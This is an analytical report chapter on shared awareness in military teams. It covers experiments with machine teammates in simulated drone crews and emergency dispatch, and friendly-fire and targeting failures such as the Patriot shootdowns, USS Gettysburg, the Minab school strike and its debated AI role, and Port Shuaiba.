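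If the F-15 pilots' accounts are right, they also gained both speed and understanding. Link 16 let them spend less time working out where everyone was and more time considering what to do. Leonhard and colleagues' objection applies better to an organisation that spends less time thinking, or uses every minute it saves to start the next attack sooner. The published times from the Air Force's DASH trials do not show which of these happens.

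The choice between acting and waiting also depends on whether the action is reversible. The trucks cover five kilometres every ten minutes. If the brigade commander spends forty minutes confirming that they carry troops, they will have crossed the bridge. If he orders a strike after five minutes and they carry refugees, he cannot undo the strike. He can recall an aircraft, so he could send a second one immediately and wait for its report before he lets the artillery fire. Waiting is worthwhile only if he expects to learn something in time that could change his decision.

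### When sharing helps

Sharing should help most when a decision depends on a fact that someone else in the force already has. The force's radars could locate the nine fast aircraft that the F-15 pilots needed to find, but no sensor could show the captain outside the village whom to trust. This is probably the main reason the improvement with Link 16 should not be generalized to all warfare.

The information also has to arrive in a form that the recipient can absorb in the time available. Link 16 replaced spoken position reports with a picture, which gave pilots more information and reduced their work. A network that adds forty messages to an officer's inbox increases the officer's work. People who work largely independently also gain less from sharing information. If two patrols have separate areas and do not share vehicles, supplies or artillery, each may need to know little more than where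 the other's area begins.

Recipients must also have the authority and means to act. In 1991, commanders could respond to the Iraqi tanks within moments because they didn't have to ask General Franks first. If they had needed his permission, their shared understanding would have saved much less time.

Giving subordinates more freedom doesn't by itself create shared awareness. CNA, the parent organisation of the Center for Naval Analyses, describes an experiment in which teams under "command by direction" seemed to have better shared awareness, and to be more accurate, than teams under "command by plan" or "command by influence". Technical and logistical problems left the investigators unsure whether the data were reliable, and they called only for further experiments. Even so, the result gives some reason to doubt that looser command and shared awareness naturally go together. A commander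 may need to establish a firm common understanding before he can safely let people depart from his orders.

For the brigade at the bridge, this would mean sending the trucks' position and the purpose of the operation to every unit that might have to move. Whoever decides which vehicles cross should get the bridge's load limit, and the rest of the staff need only know whom to ask for it. Before the artillery fires, someone who hasn't seen the recognition program's label should look at the trucks and identify them.

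## What happens when a machine takes a crew member's place?

Between 2011 and 2016, Cooke and colleagues used software as the pilot in a simulated drone crew and compared these crews with all-human ones. The same laboratory then ran an experiment in which the displays and the software pilot sometimes failed. These experiments are the most detailed account of how people's communication changes when one of their teammates is a machine. They also make machine teammates look rather poor, but a later experiment with a different task and different software did not.

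### The crew and its task

The crew had 40 minutes to photograph as many targets as it could. The navigator planned the route and issued limits on speed and altitude, the pilot controlled the heading, altitude and airspeed, and the photographer set the camera and took the pictures. Most missions had 11 or 12 targets, and the busiest had 20.

Cooke and colleagues divide good coordination at each target into three steps: information from the navigator, negotiation between the pilot and photographer, and feedback from the photographer. If the pilot and photographer negotiate first, they may agree on an altitude outside the navigator's limits.

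The researchers turned the timing of these messages into a coordination score:

κ = (F − I) / (F − N)

Here I, N and F are the times of the information, the negotiation and the feedback. If they come at minutes 1, 2 and 4, the score is 3/2, or 1.5. If the navigator's information comes at minute 3, after the negotiation, the score is 1/2, or 0.5. A score above 1 means the information came before the negotiation.

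The crews communicated by text, partly because the software could handle text better than speech. To see what difference this made, the researchers first compared ten all-human crews that typed with ten that talked. Recipients took 10.5 seconds on average to open a typed message. The crews that talked scored higher in every mission, but the difference was not statistically significant. Shorter delays were associated with higher scores.

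### When people only believe that the pilot is a machine

In the first experiment on machine pilots, the pilot was always a human novice out of sight in another room. The experimenters told half of the 20 crews that their pilot was a person at another site and the other half that it was a computer. Any consistent difference between the groups would therefore come from what the navigators and photographers believed about the pilot.

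Mission scores were almost the same whether people believed the pilot was a remote human (averaging 259) or a computer (256). But those who believed it was a computer reported less workload by the last mission, agreed more strongly that the pilot was a good team member, and were keener to work with the same pilot again.

Crews with a supposed machine pilot also made more suggestions to one another, 696 against 511. Cooke and colleagues think this shows a greater need for control when people work with automation, but the evidence is thin. The overall difference was not significant (p = .45), so a few talkative crews could have produced it, and the researchers rely on how the gap varied between missions. It is also unclear how many people believed the pilot was a machine. When asked afterwards whether they had ever suspected that the pilot was human, 90% said yes, although the question itself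 may have given some of them the idea.

*Team cognition in remote maritime operations* (Josten, 2026) describes another experiment that used a hidden human partner. People who thought their teammate was artificial rated their team's cognition lower, although their mental models were about as similar as those in the other teams. The drone crews' ratings went the other way. They may have expected little of a computer and been pleasantly surprised because the "computer" was a person who understood everything they typed. Either way, people's opinion of a machine teammate is a poor guide to how well the team works.

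Some of the experiment's roadblocks were breaks in communication, such as messages from the photographer that never reached the pilot. Most crews didn't notice these breaks because late replies are normal in text chat, so the researchers had to drop their measure of team situation awareness. A headquarters that coordinates by text could have the same problem, since an officer who hasn't replied may be busy or may never have received the message.

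### A cognitive model as the pilot

For the second experiment, the U.S. Air Force Research Laboratory supplied a real machine pilot. Its developers had built it in ACT-R, a framework for simulating human thought with if-then rules and separate modules for memory, vision and movement. The pilot had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words, and it could handle misspellings. It still had trouble with the many ways people phrase things, so the experimenters gave the navigator and photographer a template for their messages.

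Thirty crews flew five missions each. The machine flew the aircraft in ten crews, and a human novice flew it in another ten. In the remaining ten, an experimenter flew the aircraft and followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moments.

The mission score starts at 1,000 and loses points for things like missed targets, slow photography and time spent in an alarm state. The pilot's score loses points for alarms and for straying from the route. Target efficiency falls the longer a crew spends at a target before getting a good picture.

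| Average result | Machine pilot | Novice pilot | Experimenter as pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Target efficiency | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Mission scores did not differ significantly between crews with machine pilots and crews with novices, and both groups did much worse than crews with an experimenter. However, the machine pilot flew less well than the novices, and its crews processed targets less efficiently. The three scores penalise different things, so a crew can match another on one score and do worse on a different one. The observers' ratings deserve less weight than the other measures because the two observers agreed only moderately often.

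In 120 earlier test runs with simple software partners, the machine pilot averaged 889, well above the human novices. With people in the other two seats, it averaged 608, and its scores varied about three times as much as the novices' did. Malfunctions may explain part of the drop. In four missions the program stopped interacting with the crew even when people wrote to it properly, and the researchers replaced the missing scores with statistical estimates. Still, the contrast suggests that anyone buying a machine teammate should be wary of results from tests with software partners, because such partners send the expected message in the expected form.

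The novices also improved with practice, while the machine pilot's scores fell between the first mission and the fourth.

### A pilot that volunteers little

The machine pilot could request the information it needed to fly, but it was bad at giving its crewmates the information they needed in time for them to use it. Suppose the photographer cannot take a sharp picture until the aircraft reaches 3,000 feet. A good human pilot tells her when he gets there. If he doesn't, she has to ask, then wait for him to open the message and answer, while the aircraft flies on towards the target. She also gets less practice in anticipating what he will need from her, because they communicate by request.

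Novice crews learned to avoid this. They made 14.2 inquiries about each other's status in the first mission and only 7.4 in the last. In crews with an experimenter as pilot, inquiries fell from 17.9 to 12.7. With the machine pilot, they hardly changed, going from 5.5 to 5.8.

It seems that the crews with machine pilots exchanged little information about each other's situation and did not improve. In Cooke and colleagues' counts, these crews sent the fewest status updates and also made the fewest inquiries, even in the last mission. They repeated requests more often, but still less than once per mission on average. Cooke and colleagues conclude that these crews pulled information more than they pushed it, which seems less accurate given the low number of inquiries.

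The researchers call the spread of one member's habits through a crew "entrainment." The navigators and photographers in all three groups came from the same pool of students, yet they communicated differently depending on who or what was flying. With the machine pilot, the pattern of messages became rigid, partly because all three members were silent for stretches. With a novice pilot it was erratic, and with an experimenter it fell in between.

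Crews that communicate less can still perform well. Josten describes a study of submarine control rooms in which crews seated in an inward-facing circle talked significantly less than crews in a conventional layout and completed more of their tasks. In the first drone experiment, too, crews that sent more messages tended to score lower. The machine pilot's crewmates lacked the right message at the right time, which counting messages would not reveal.

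The crews with an experimenter as pilot show how much one member might improve a crew's performance. Cooke and colleagues suggest that software with the experimenter's communication habits could train human crews by working with them. This is plausible, but the experimenter was also an expert at flying the simulated aircraft, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better flying and how much from better communication. A fourth group, with a novice pilot who followed the communication script, would have been useful.

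### Did machine pilots make crews worse at handling roadblocks?

Published accounts disagree about whether teams do worse when a machine replaces a crew member. In the second experiment, Cooke and colleagues found no significant difference between crews with machine pilots and crews with novices in how often they overcame a roadblock, such as a new target that appeared during the mission. But Josten reports that human-autonomy teams score significantly lower on CAST, which tests whether the right members notice a roadblock and deal with it together. Kim (2021), in *Team Situation Awareness in Next Generation Combat Vehicle*, likewise cites earlier work by Demir and colleagues to show that such teams have less awareness than all-human teams and perform worse.

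Most of the conflict probably comes from grouping two kinds of human crew together. The odds here are the chance of overcoming a roadblock divided by the chance of failing. Crews with an experimenter had 4.17 times the odds of crews with novices. Crews with machine pilots had 0.144 times the odds of crews with an experimenter, or about a seventh. Multiplying the two figures gives 0.60, so the odds with a machine pilot were about 40% lower than with a novice.

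If crews with novices overcame half of their roadblocks, these ratios would mean that crews with machine pilots overcame about 38% and crews with an experimenter about 81%. The gap between the machine-pilot crews and the novice crews could be due to chance (p = .194). But with only ten crews in each group, the experiment could have missed a real difference of that size, so "equally well" is an overstatement.

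Josten does not specify which human crews he means. "Significantly lower" is correct if he means crews that had an experimenter, and it might be correct if he means all the human crews pooled together. It is not correct for novices alone, at least on this measure. The result could also depend on the measure. The second experiment used only the simple pass-or-fail version, and a crew whose pilot volunteers little could do worse on a full CAST score.

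Crews also met different numbers of roadblocks, because the experimenters triggered them when the aircraft reached certain points on the route. Crews with a machine or a novice as pilot met fewer than crews with an experimenter as pilot. The safest conclusion is that crews handled surprises far worse with a machine pilot than with a trained human pilot, and possibly a little worse than with a novice.

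### When the display or the pilot fails

The third experiment examined what happens when the technology fails. The pilot was again a hidden person, this time a trained experimenter who imitated how the software communicated. Crews flew ten missions in two sessions, one or two weeks apart. The first mission had no failures.

After that, the researchers introduced automation failures, which put wrong information on the pilot's or photographer's display, such as a wrong distance to the next target. They also introduced autonomy failures, in which the supposed machine pilot itself malfunctioned. In the tenth mission, which had the heaviest workload, they added a simulated cyber-attack.

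The crews' mission scores, target efficiency and teamwork ratings all rose over the ten missions. These crews also came to push more information and pull less, which the crews using the real software in the second experiment had not managed. The improving crews may have had more time to learn, or it may have helped that their pilot was a person pretending to be a program, who could understand an oddly worded message.

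As the missions went on, the crews overcame more of the automation failures but fewer of the autonomy failures, and they handled the cyber-attack badly. A wrong figure on one person's display is relatively easy to catch because a colleague may have the right one. When the pilot is at fault, the navigator and photographer have to doubt the teammate that is flying the aircraft and telling them where it is. They may also have become more trusting after several missions in which the pilot mostly did well. The experiment did not isolate this effect, and the later failures may simply have been harder. The poor response to the cyber-attack is hard to interpret because the attack came only once, in the busiest mission.

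The researchers describe two crews in the tenth mission. One communicated more during each of the three kinds of failure and overcame them all. The other communicated more during the automation failure and overcame it, but its navigator sent nothing during the autonomy failure, and the crew overcame neither that failure nor the attack. These cases fit the view that a team's awareness lies in its interaction, but they fit equally well with the simpler idea that people send messages when they have noticed a problem, and that the second crew's navigator hadn't noticed one. The experiment included no crews with an openly human pilot, so we don't know whether such crews would have coped better.

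### NeoCITIES

McNeese, Schelble and colleagues (2021), in *Who/What is My Teammate?*, found almost the opposite using an emergency simulation called NeoCITIES. Three players ran the police, fire and hazardous-materials services of a fictional city, and many events needed help from more than one service. A collision involving a tanker, for example, required a squad car, a fire truck and a chemical truck. An event expired if the right help did not arrive in time.

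The researchers compared ten teams of each of four kinds: three people, two people and one AI agent, one person and two agents, and three agents. They had trained the agents by reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts its behaviour to earn a numerical reward. The reward depended on moving resources closer to events that needed them. A single model learned all three roles over 200,000 rounds of practice. The agents could not send or read chat messages.

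The all-AI teams scored highest and the all-human teams lowest. The mixed teams scored in between, with no significant difference between those with one agent and those with two. The all-human teams also had the lowest scores for team situation awareness, while the other three kinds of team did not differ significantly from one another.

A pilot that said too little held back the drone crews, but silent machines did well in NeoCITIES, partly because the players there had much less need to tell each other anything. In the drone task, the pilot had to learn from a colleague what altitude would suit the camera. In NeoCITIES, a card for each event showed which of the required resources had already arrived, and the agents received the positions of events and resources as data. An agent that sent the right truck promptly had therefore done most of what its teammates needed.

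The experiment also compared expert agents with human beginners. The 60 participants, recruited online and paid three dollars each, read a training page and then played five five-minute rounds. In the drone experiment, a trained human pilot raised the mission score from 249 to 398, but the NeoCITIES experiment had no comparable group of trained people. The ten all-AI teams were the same model playing the game ten times. The experiment shows that well-trained software can beat untrained people at dispatching emergency vehicles, but not that AI teams are better than human teams in general.

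The awareness result adds little to this. A team could earn up to three points for sending the correct resources in the correct order and up to two for having them arrive close together. The score was therefore based on vehicle movements, and nobody asked the players what they knew. The performance score also rewarded quick, correct dispatch, so the same actions would earn a fast dispatcher a good score on both measures.

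People, however, rated their teams lower when the teams included agents. On a 100-point scale of perceived team cognition, all-human teams averaged 74.8, teams with one agent averaged 43.8, and teams with two averaged 43.0, a drop of about 42%. The paper's abstract gives the drop as 58%, but that is roughly the share of the score that remained. Some of the drop may come from the questions. One item was "My teammates consistently demonstrate effective listening skills", which would be odd to say of a teammate that cannot receive messages.

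McNeese and colleagues also found that teams with a stronger sense of interaction scored lower. The all-human teams had both the highest interaction ratings and the lowest scores, so combining all the teams in one analysis will tend to produce a negative relationship, even if teams of the same kind do better when they interact more. The finding therefore does not mean that feeling like a team makes people perform badly.

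### Dividing the work in advance

When a machine communicates little, a commander could try to compensate by giving people more precise tasks. Kim tested something close to this in a simulation of future combat vehicles, with 22 teams of three people working alongside two remote combat vehicles. Some teams received a list of each operator's tasks in every phase of the mission, while others were told only which area they could safely work in and had to divide up the tasks themselves.

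The teams with a list had better CAST scores for artillery calls than the teams without one. Kim had expected the teams without a list to develop better awareness, because they would have to talk more. The two groups did not differ in how they dealt with unexpected events, in the accuracy of their maps, or in their answers to SAGAT questions. More complex tasks did not affect awareness either.

With so few teams and several measures, the one significant result could be a fluke. If it is real, it makes sense that a task list would help more with a call for artillery, which planners can anticipate, than with an unexpected event. Kim notes that in an earlier comparison of training methods, crews trained with repeated disruptions adapted best to new conditions, while those who had practised a fixed procedure adapted least well. A unit might sensibly divide tasks clearly for routine work and also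 practise regularly for a vehicle or data link failing without warning.

The study compared two ways of instructing people. Every team had the same mix of people and vehicles, so the study cannot show whether the vehicles helped or hindered.

### What depended on the machines of the time

Some of these results depended on the software available at the time. The drone crews needed a template because their pilot had trouble with ordinary phrasing, and the NeoCITIES agents could not chat at all. By 2026, officers at the African Lion exercise in Morocco were asking a language model questions in plain English. A pilot built on such a model should need no template, and an emergency dispatcher built on one could at least acknowledge a message. The low ratings for team cognition in NeoCITIES might then rise, even if the team performed no better.

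Josten writes in the present tense that synthetic agents fail to anticipate what people intend in unusual situations, but he relies mainly on conference papers from 2018 and 2019. His claim is therefore better evidence about the machines of that period than about current ones.

Fluency alone would not fix the machine pilot's main fault, though, because a language model could answer all the photographer's questions perfectly and still leave her to ask them. To tell her, before she asks, that the aircraft has reached 3,000 feet, the software needs some representation of her task and of what is already on her screen, and it has to send the message early enough. Designers could instruct it to announce each altitude, but a fixed rule would cover only the needs they had foreseen, and too many announcements would give her more to read.

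Fluent software could also make misunderstandings harder to notice, a problem the template helped to prevent. If the photographer had typed "lower, same as last time", the old pilot program might not have responded, and she would have known something was wrong. A language model may pick the wrong earlier target and reply with a confident, well-written confirmation. Unless the reply includes the altitude, she has little reason to check.

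Other findings depend much less on the software. There was no machine in the experiment on belief or in the one with failures and cyber-attacks. People overlooked broken links because they expected delays in text chat, which could happen with any teammate. The pilot who helped by requesting and passing on information at the right moment was human.

The second drone experiment would be worth repeating with two versions of a language-model pilot that use the same flight software. One version would only answer questions, while the other would also send information its crewmates were likely to need. Since both would fly equally well, any difference in how the crews handled roadblocks would have to come from how the pilots communicated. The researchers should also count how often the navigator and photographer volunteer information to each other, since the old machine pilot's silence seems to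 have made them volunteer less.

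## How has shared awareness broken down in military operations?

The simulated drone crews got better at catching a wrong figure on a display but worse at coping with a faulty machine pilot. In real operations with live missiles, people have faced both kinds of failure at once. Two cases in which American air defences shot down friendly aircraft are fairly well documented, because investigators published at least part of what they found. Much less is public about an American strike on an Iranian school in 2026, where the role of AI is in dispute, or about a drone attack the next day that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait.

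### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks objects by radar and fires missiles to intercept them. Late on 22 March 2003, a battery hit a British Tornado returning to an air base in Kuwait (The Register, 2004, citing the Ministry of Defence's accident summary). On 2 April, two Patriot missiles hit an F/A-18C returning to an American carrier.

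The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, examined what went wrong. The aircrews were flying home, but on the ground one aircraft was classified as a "tactical ballistic missile" and the other as an "anti-radiation missile", which homes in on radar. If the second classification had been right, the battery could have been the target, and its crew would have had good reason to fire quickly.

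The operators had little other information to check the label against. An identification friend or foe (IFF) system sends a coded radio signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies. The Board found that the version in use, Mode IV, performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had resolved to fix it. British officials linked the Tornado's loss to a failure of its IFF.

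Another radar might have exposed the mistake. The coalition's air defences also included AWACS radar aircraft and warships with the Aegis combat system. The Board found that the links between these defences, and the ability to match one radar's tracks with another's, were "simply not there", although people tend to assume that such systems routinely share what they detect. A Patriot battery could be isolated on the battlefield. Its closest connection was to its battalion headquarters, and in some cases even that was weak.

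Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and operators learned in training to trust the software. This would make sense in a heavy missile attack, when a crew has no time to examine every track. But in 30 days of war, Patriot crews engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many more friendly flights than missiles, even rare errors could make the software's missile labels a poor reason to fire. If the software had recognised every real missile and mislabelled one friendly flight in 10,000, it would have labelled about four aircraft as missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of its missile labels would have been wrong. At one flight in 1,000, about four in five would have been wrong.

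Using the automated system, Patriot crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. The Board therefore did not want to abandon the system. It recommended repairing the IFF, giving operators more control, and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. By the end of 2004, the Army had modified some of Patriot's hardware and software and updated its tactics.

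### USS Gettysburg

More than twenty years later, a better-connected force made a similar mistake. Shortly before 2 a.m. on 22 December 2024, a U.S. Navy F/A-18F Super Hornet was approaching the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser USS Gettysburg, which was in charge of air defence for the carrier's group of ships, launched a missile at the jet. The Houthis, a rebel movement in Yemen, had just attacked the group with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles, so the pilot first assumed the cruiser was firing at one of those. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which draws on the Navy's investigation, the two crew members ejected once they saw the missile turn towards them. Both survived.

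The crew of a second Super Hornet, about a minute behind, saw the explosion and then another missile coming towards them. The pilot switched on the afterburners. The missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet and fell into the sea.

The crew in the combat information center of the cruiser Gettysburg, the room from which they fight the ship, identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile. The aircrews knew they were coming in to land, and the people waiting for them on the carrier presumably knew too. The sailors on watch in the cruiser did not know that its identification friend or foe (IFF) system was not working.

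This last mistake affected how they interpreted everything else they saw. Suppose a friendly jet answers 98 times out of 100 when the equipment works, and an enemy missile never answers. Silence is then 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet. If faults block half of the answers, a friendly jet will be silent 51 times out of 100, so silence is only about twice as likely from a missile. A watch officer who doesn't know about the fault will treat weak evidence as strong. Several sailors told investigators that the IFF often failed, for example by displaying stale information, but the people on duty could not tell from this that it was failing that night.

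Other sources of information that could have corrected them were also unreliable. Link 16, the data link that had helped the F-15 pilots so much in the 1990s trials, had dropped out repeatedly in the preceding days and hours. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagement. A radar aircraft overhead had problems with its radar. The carrier and the cruiser gave the aircrews conflicting information. The cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. By the time commanders realised that the target might be friendly, it was too late to use "Bittersweet", the Navy's code word for possible friendly fire, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

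Gettysburg had spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the carrier group. It had rejoined the group in the Red Sea three days before it and took no part in planning the attack on Yemen that preceded the Houthis' response. In U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy blames a lack of training together, cohesion across the group, and "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means that sailors speak up, and persist, when they think a colleague or superior is making a mistake.

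The investigators nevertheless held the cruiser's captain responsible. They concluded that he had low situational awareness, that his team could not help him regain it, and that his decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him. But some of the information they counted as available was on other ships or in equipment that was failing. The Navy relieved the captain just over a month later. It also found that the IFF software problem affected other ships, spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, and began 15 training initiatives.

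### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American air campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Pentagon has not published its investigation. The fullest account, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), relies on unnamed officials who took part in it. They describe a series of smaller failures rather than one catastrophic decision.

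The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 the school was walled off from the base and had separate entrances, and an image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch, play markings and brightly painted walls. The military's main intelligence database still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. One analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to that database.

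The site went into Maven under its old classification, along with other potential targets. Officers also used this software at the African Lion exercise. The site was among the targets recommended for the first day. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some people at U.S. Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

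The officials' account and Palantir's defence are compatible, because Maven may have worked as its makers intended while some users had a faulty mental model of what it did. Two people familiar with the company's contracts said that military users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract describes. Another person familiar with the matter said that after the strike Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. Some users had apparently believed that Maven already did something close to this.

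Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders have traditionally all helped assess targets. But if they all start from the same database entry, they share its errors, however many people review it. Someone had to compare the entry with a recent picture or find the analyst's note to catch the error.

The officials also say that the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming assault left less time to finalise targets. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Staff had previously needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but with Maven they did much of this work in several minutes. Nothing in the account suggests that they used the time saved to examine individual buildings.

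After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021, the Biden administration built up specialist teams to reduce civilian harm. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had recently dismantled most of them, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. This separate check was routine but not mandatory, and it is unclear whether it would have raised doubts about the target.

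### The dispute over AI's role

Critics and officials often seem to be answering different questions about Minab. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said that AI helped his staff process large amounts of information quickly while humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not show that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), though this was his opinion rather than the finding of an inquiry.

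The more serious criticism applies even if a person gave the approval. On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in Congress held a hearing on military AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) quotes Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, telling the commission that "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She argued that in many cases the person who makes the final decision lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the machine's recommendation. Cooper's statement about final authority doesn't answer this, but Mysyshyn's argument is about AI-assisted targeting in general and is not evidence of what any officer at Central Command knew or did.

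To establish over-reliance, investigators would have to show that people skipped a check because they assumed the software had done it. People reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, which is some evidence of this, but the claim comes only from unnamed officials describing an unpublished inquiry. It would help to know whether Maven displayed the age of the classification, whether anyone opened a recent image of the building, and how long each reviewer spent on it.

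Outdated data is a simpler explanation. The building's classification was years out of date before the Pentagon made Maven central to its operations, so planners compiling a target list by hand from the same database could have chosen the same building. In that case, AI would have contributed mainly through speed and misplaced confidence, and perhaps very little. However, planners who spent hours on a list might have had more chances to notice a playground.

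A United Nations fact-finding mission placed more of the responsibility on the decision to attack. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that American forces carried out the strike and that it was a war crime. The mission concluded that the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. It found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

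According to the mission, the Americans relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without adequately verifying it. The officials instead attributed the strike to an outdated database entry. Both could have contributed, but if the mission is right, correcting the database might not have prevented the strike.

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump said in July that he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. In October, Hegseth's advisers told some Pentagon staff that the report would not come out before the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officials had described the investigation as nearly complete for several months, while the Pentagon said publicly that it was still under way. A defence bill in the House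 of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it.

### The "all clear" at Port Shuaiba

On 1 March 2026, the day after the Minab strike, an Iranian drone hit an American command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. Soldiers had been sheltering in bunkers since 7 a.m. At about 9.38 an "all clear" came over the port's loudspeaker, and they went back to work and took off their protective gear. The drone came through the roof about 20 minutes later. Neither radar nor any other defence had detected it, and no alarm sounded, according to the Army report described in *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (The Straits Times, 2026).

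The loudspeaker had given everyone the same wrong information. A clear radar screen is reassuring only if the radar can detect the threat. The nearest Patriot system was more than ten miles away and, according to WSOC-TV's *US soldiers' accounts contradict Army's finding that it made 'every effort'*, poorly suited to shooting down Iranian drones. Soldiers had also seen small drones hovering over the port the night before, and some thought the Iranians were testing the defences and watching how people reacted to alarms.

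The accounts conflict over whether awareness was the problem. The Army concluded that it had made every effort to protect the soldiers. But several soldiers said in sworn statements that they had tried to get a counter-drone system in the days before the attack. One said the Army had replied that this was "not a priority" for the site. The Army also refused a request for overhead cover because another location had priority. These soldiers understood the danger well enough to ask for equipment, and a better common picture of the port would not have stopped a drone without that equipment.

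### Where the contrary evidence was

In all four cases, someone in the force had information that did not fit the mistaken belief, though at Port Shuaiba the information was only a reason for suspicion.

| Case | Mistaken belief | Who had evidence against it | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | Two aircraft were incoming missiles | The aircrews, and possibly other radar operators | Poor IFF and missing data links |
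| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Approaching jets were cruise missiles | The aircrews, and people calling for a cease-fire | Faulty IFF and Link 16, and calls that had no effect |
| Minab, 2026 | A school was a Revolutionary Guard facility | An analyst, and anyone with recent satellite images | Unconnected databases and little checking |
| Port Shuaiba, 2026 | It was safe to leave the bunkers | Soldiers who had seen drones the night before | Radar that did not detect the attacking drone |

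Whether sharing more information could prevent such accidents depends on how awareness failed. The Patriot operators were cut off, so a track from an AWACS aircraft could have given them a reason to hold fire. At Minab, copying the database entry to more headquarters would only have spread the false belief. The analyst's note was better evidence than another copy of the entry because the analyst had looked at the site.

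Connecting the analyst's system to the main database might not have been enough either. If the note had arrived as one of thousands of remarks and nobody had changed the classification field, Maven would still have received the old label. Someone needed to be responsible for resolving the contradiction between the note and the label before the site became a target.

People also drew conclusions from silence. Gettysburg's crew got no valid friendly reply from the jets and did not know that the equipment they were using to check was broken. Some Central Command staff apparently expected Maven to warn them if the intelligence was stale, so they could have taken the lack of a warning as approval. At Port Shuaiba, no alarm sounded because nothing had detected the drone. In each case, people could easily mistake a system that was unable to detect a problem for one that had found none. A test of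 shared awareness that only asked crews about the enemy would miss this, so testers should also ask which sensors are working and what the software is checking.

Lack of time explains some of these failures better than others. A Patriot crew facing what looked like a missile had little time to investigate, as did the captain of a cruiser under attack. At Minab, the rush before the campaign may have prevented a last check, but the United States had had years to correct its records. Another ten minutes would have helped the final approver only if he or she had used them to check sources other than the database entry.

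### Training, equipment and command pressure

Strong evidence supports poor training as an explanation for the Patriot shootdowns. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports on an Army briefing, which acknowledged that for 12 years the officers who controlled Patriot had trained mainly to fight ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to maintain situational awareness had atrophied. This left them better prepared for the nine missiles than for the 41,000 flights. The British account of the Tornado's loss also described the American troops as inexperienced and heavily reliant on technology, but added that they lacked equipment that could have helped them identify the aircraft.

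It is hard to say how much difference better training would have made with the same faulty IFF and missing links. A more sceptical operator might have held fire, but he would still have had little information to tell a Tornado from a missile. If he had doubted every label, he might also have let a real missile through.

The Gettysburg can be roughly compared with other ships on which the Navy found the same IFF software problem. Because those ships shared the fault, it cannot by itself explain why this cruiser shot down a friendly jet. The crew's limited practice with the carrier group is a plausible part of the difference. Yet with a working IFF, even a crew that had practised too little would probably have recognised the jets. The faulty equipment and the poor preparation made each other more dangerous, so it makes little sense to single out either as the real cause.

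Command pressure is the hardest explanation to assess. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that Navy officials repeatedly called the shootdown and three other mishaps on the same deployment preventable despite the intensity of the fighting. But being tired and under attack can make a preventable mistake much more likely. At Minab, the pressure came from an order to strike a great many targets quickly. Investigators could test its effect by comparing error rates for targets planners approved in the final rush with those for targets approved earlier, but no such comparison is public.

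The armed forces are also investigating themselves, so they have to decide whom to discipline and what to admit as well as learn from the accident. An inquiry that focuses on the captain will find what he could have done differently, while one that looks at the preceding months may find that his superiors sent him to sea with a faulty system and too little practice. The Navy's report on Gettysburg includes findings of both kinds. The parts of the Army's report on Port Shuaiba that are open to review recommend no discipline, and the report's conclusion is hard to reconcile with the soldiers' statements.

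### The missing successes

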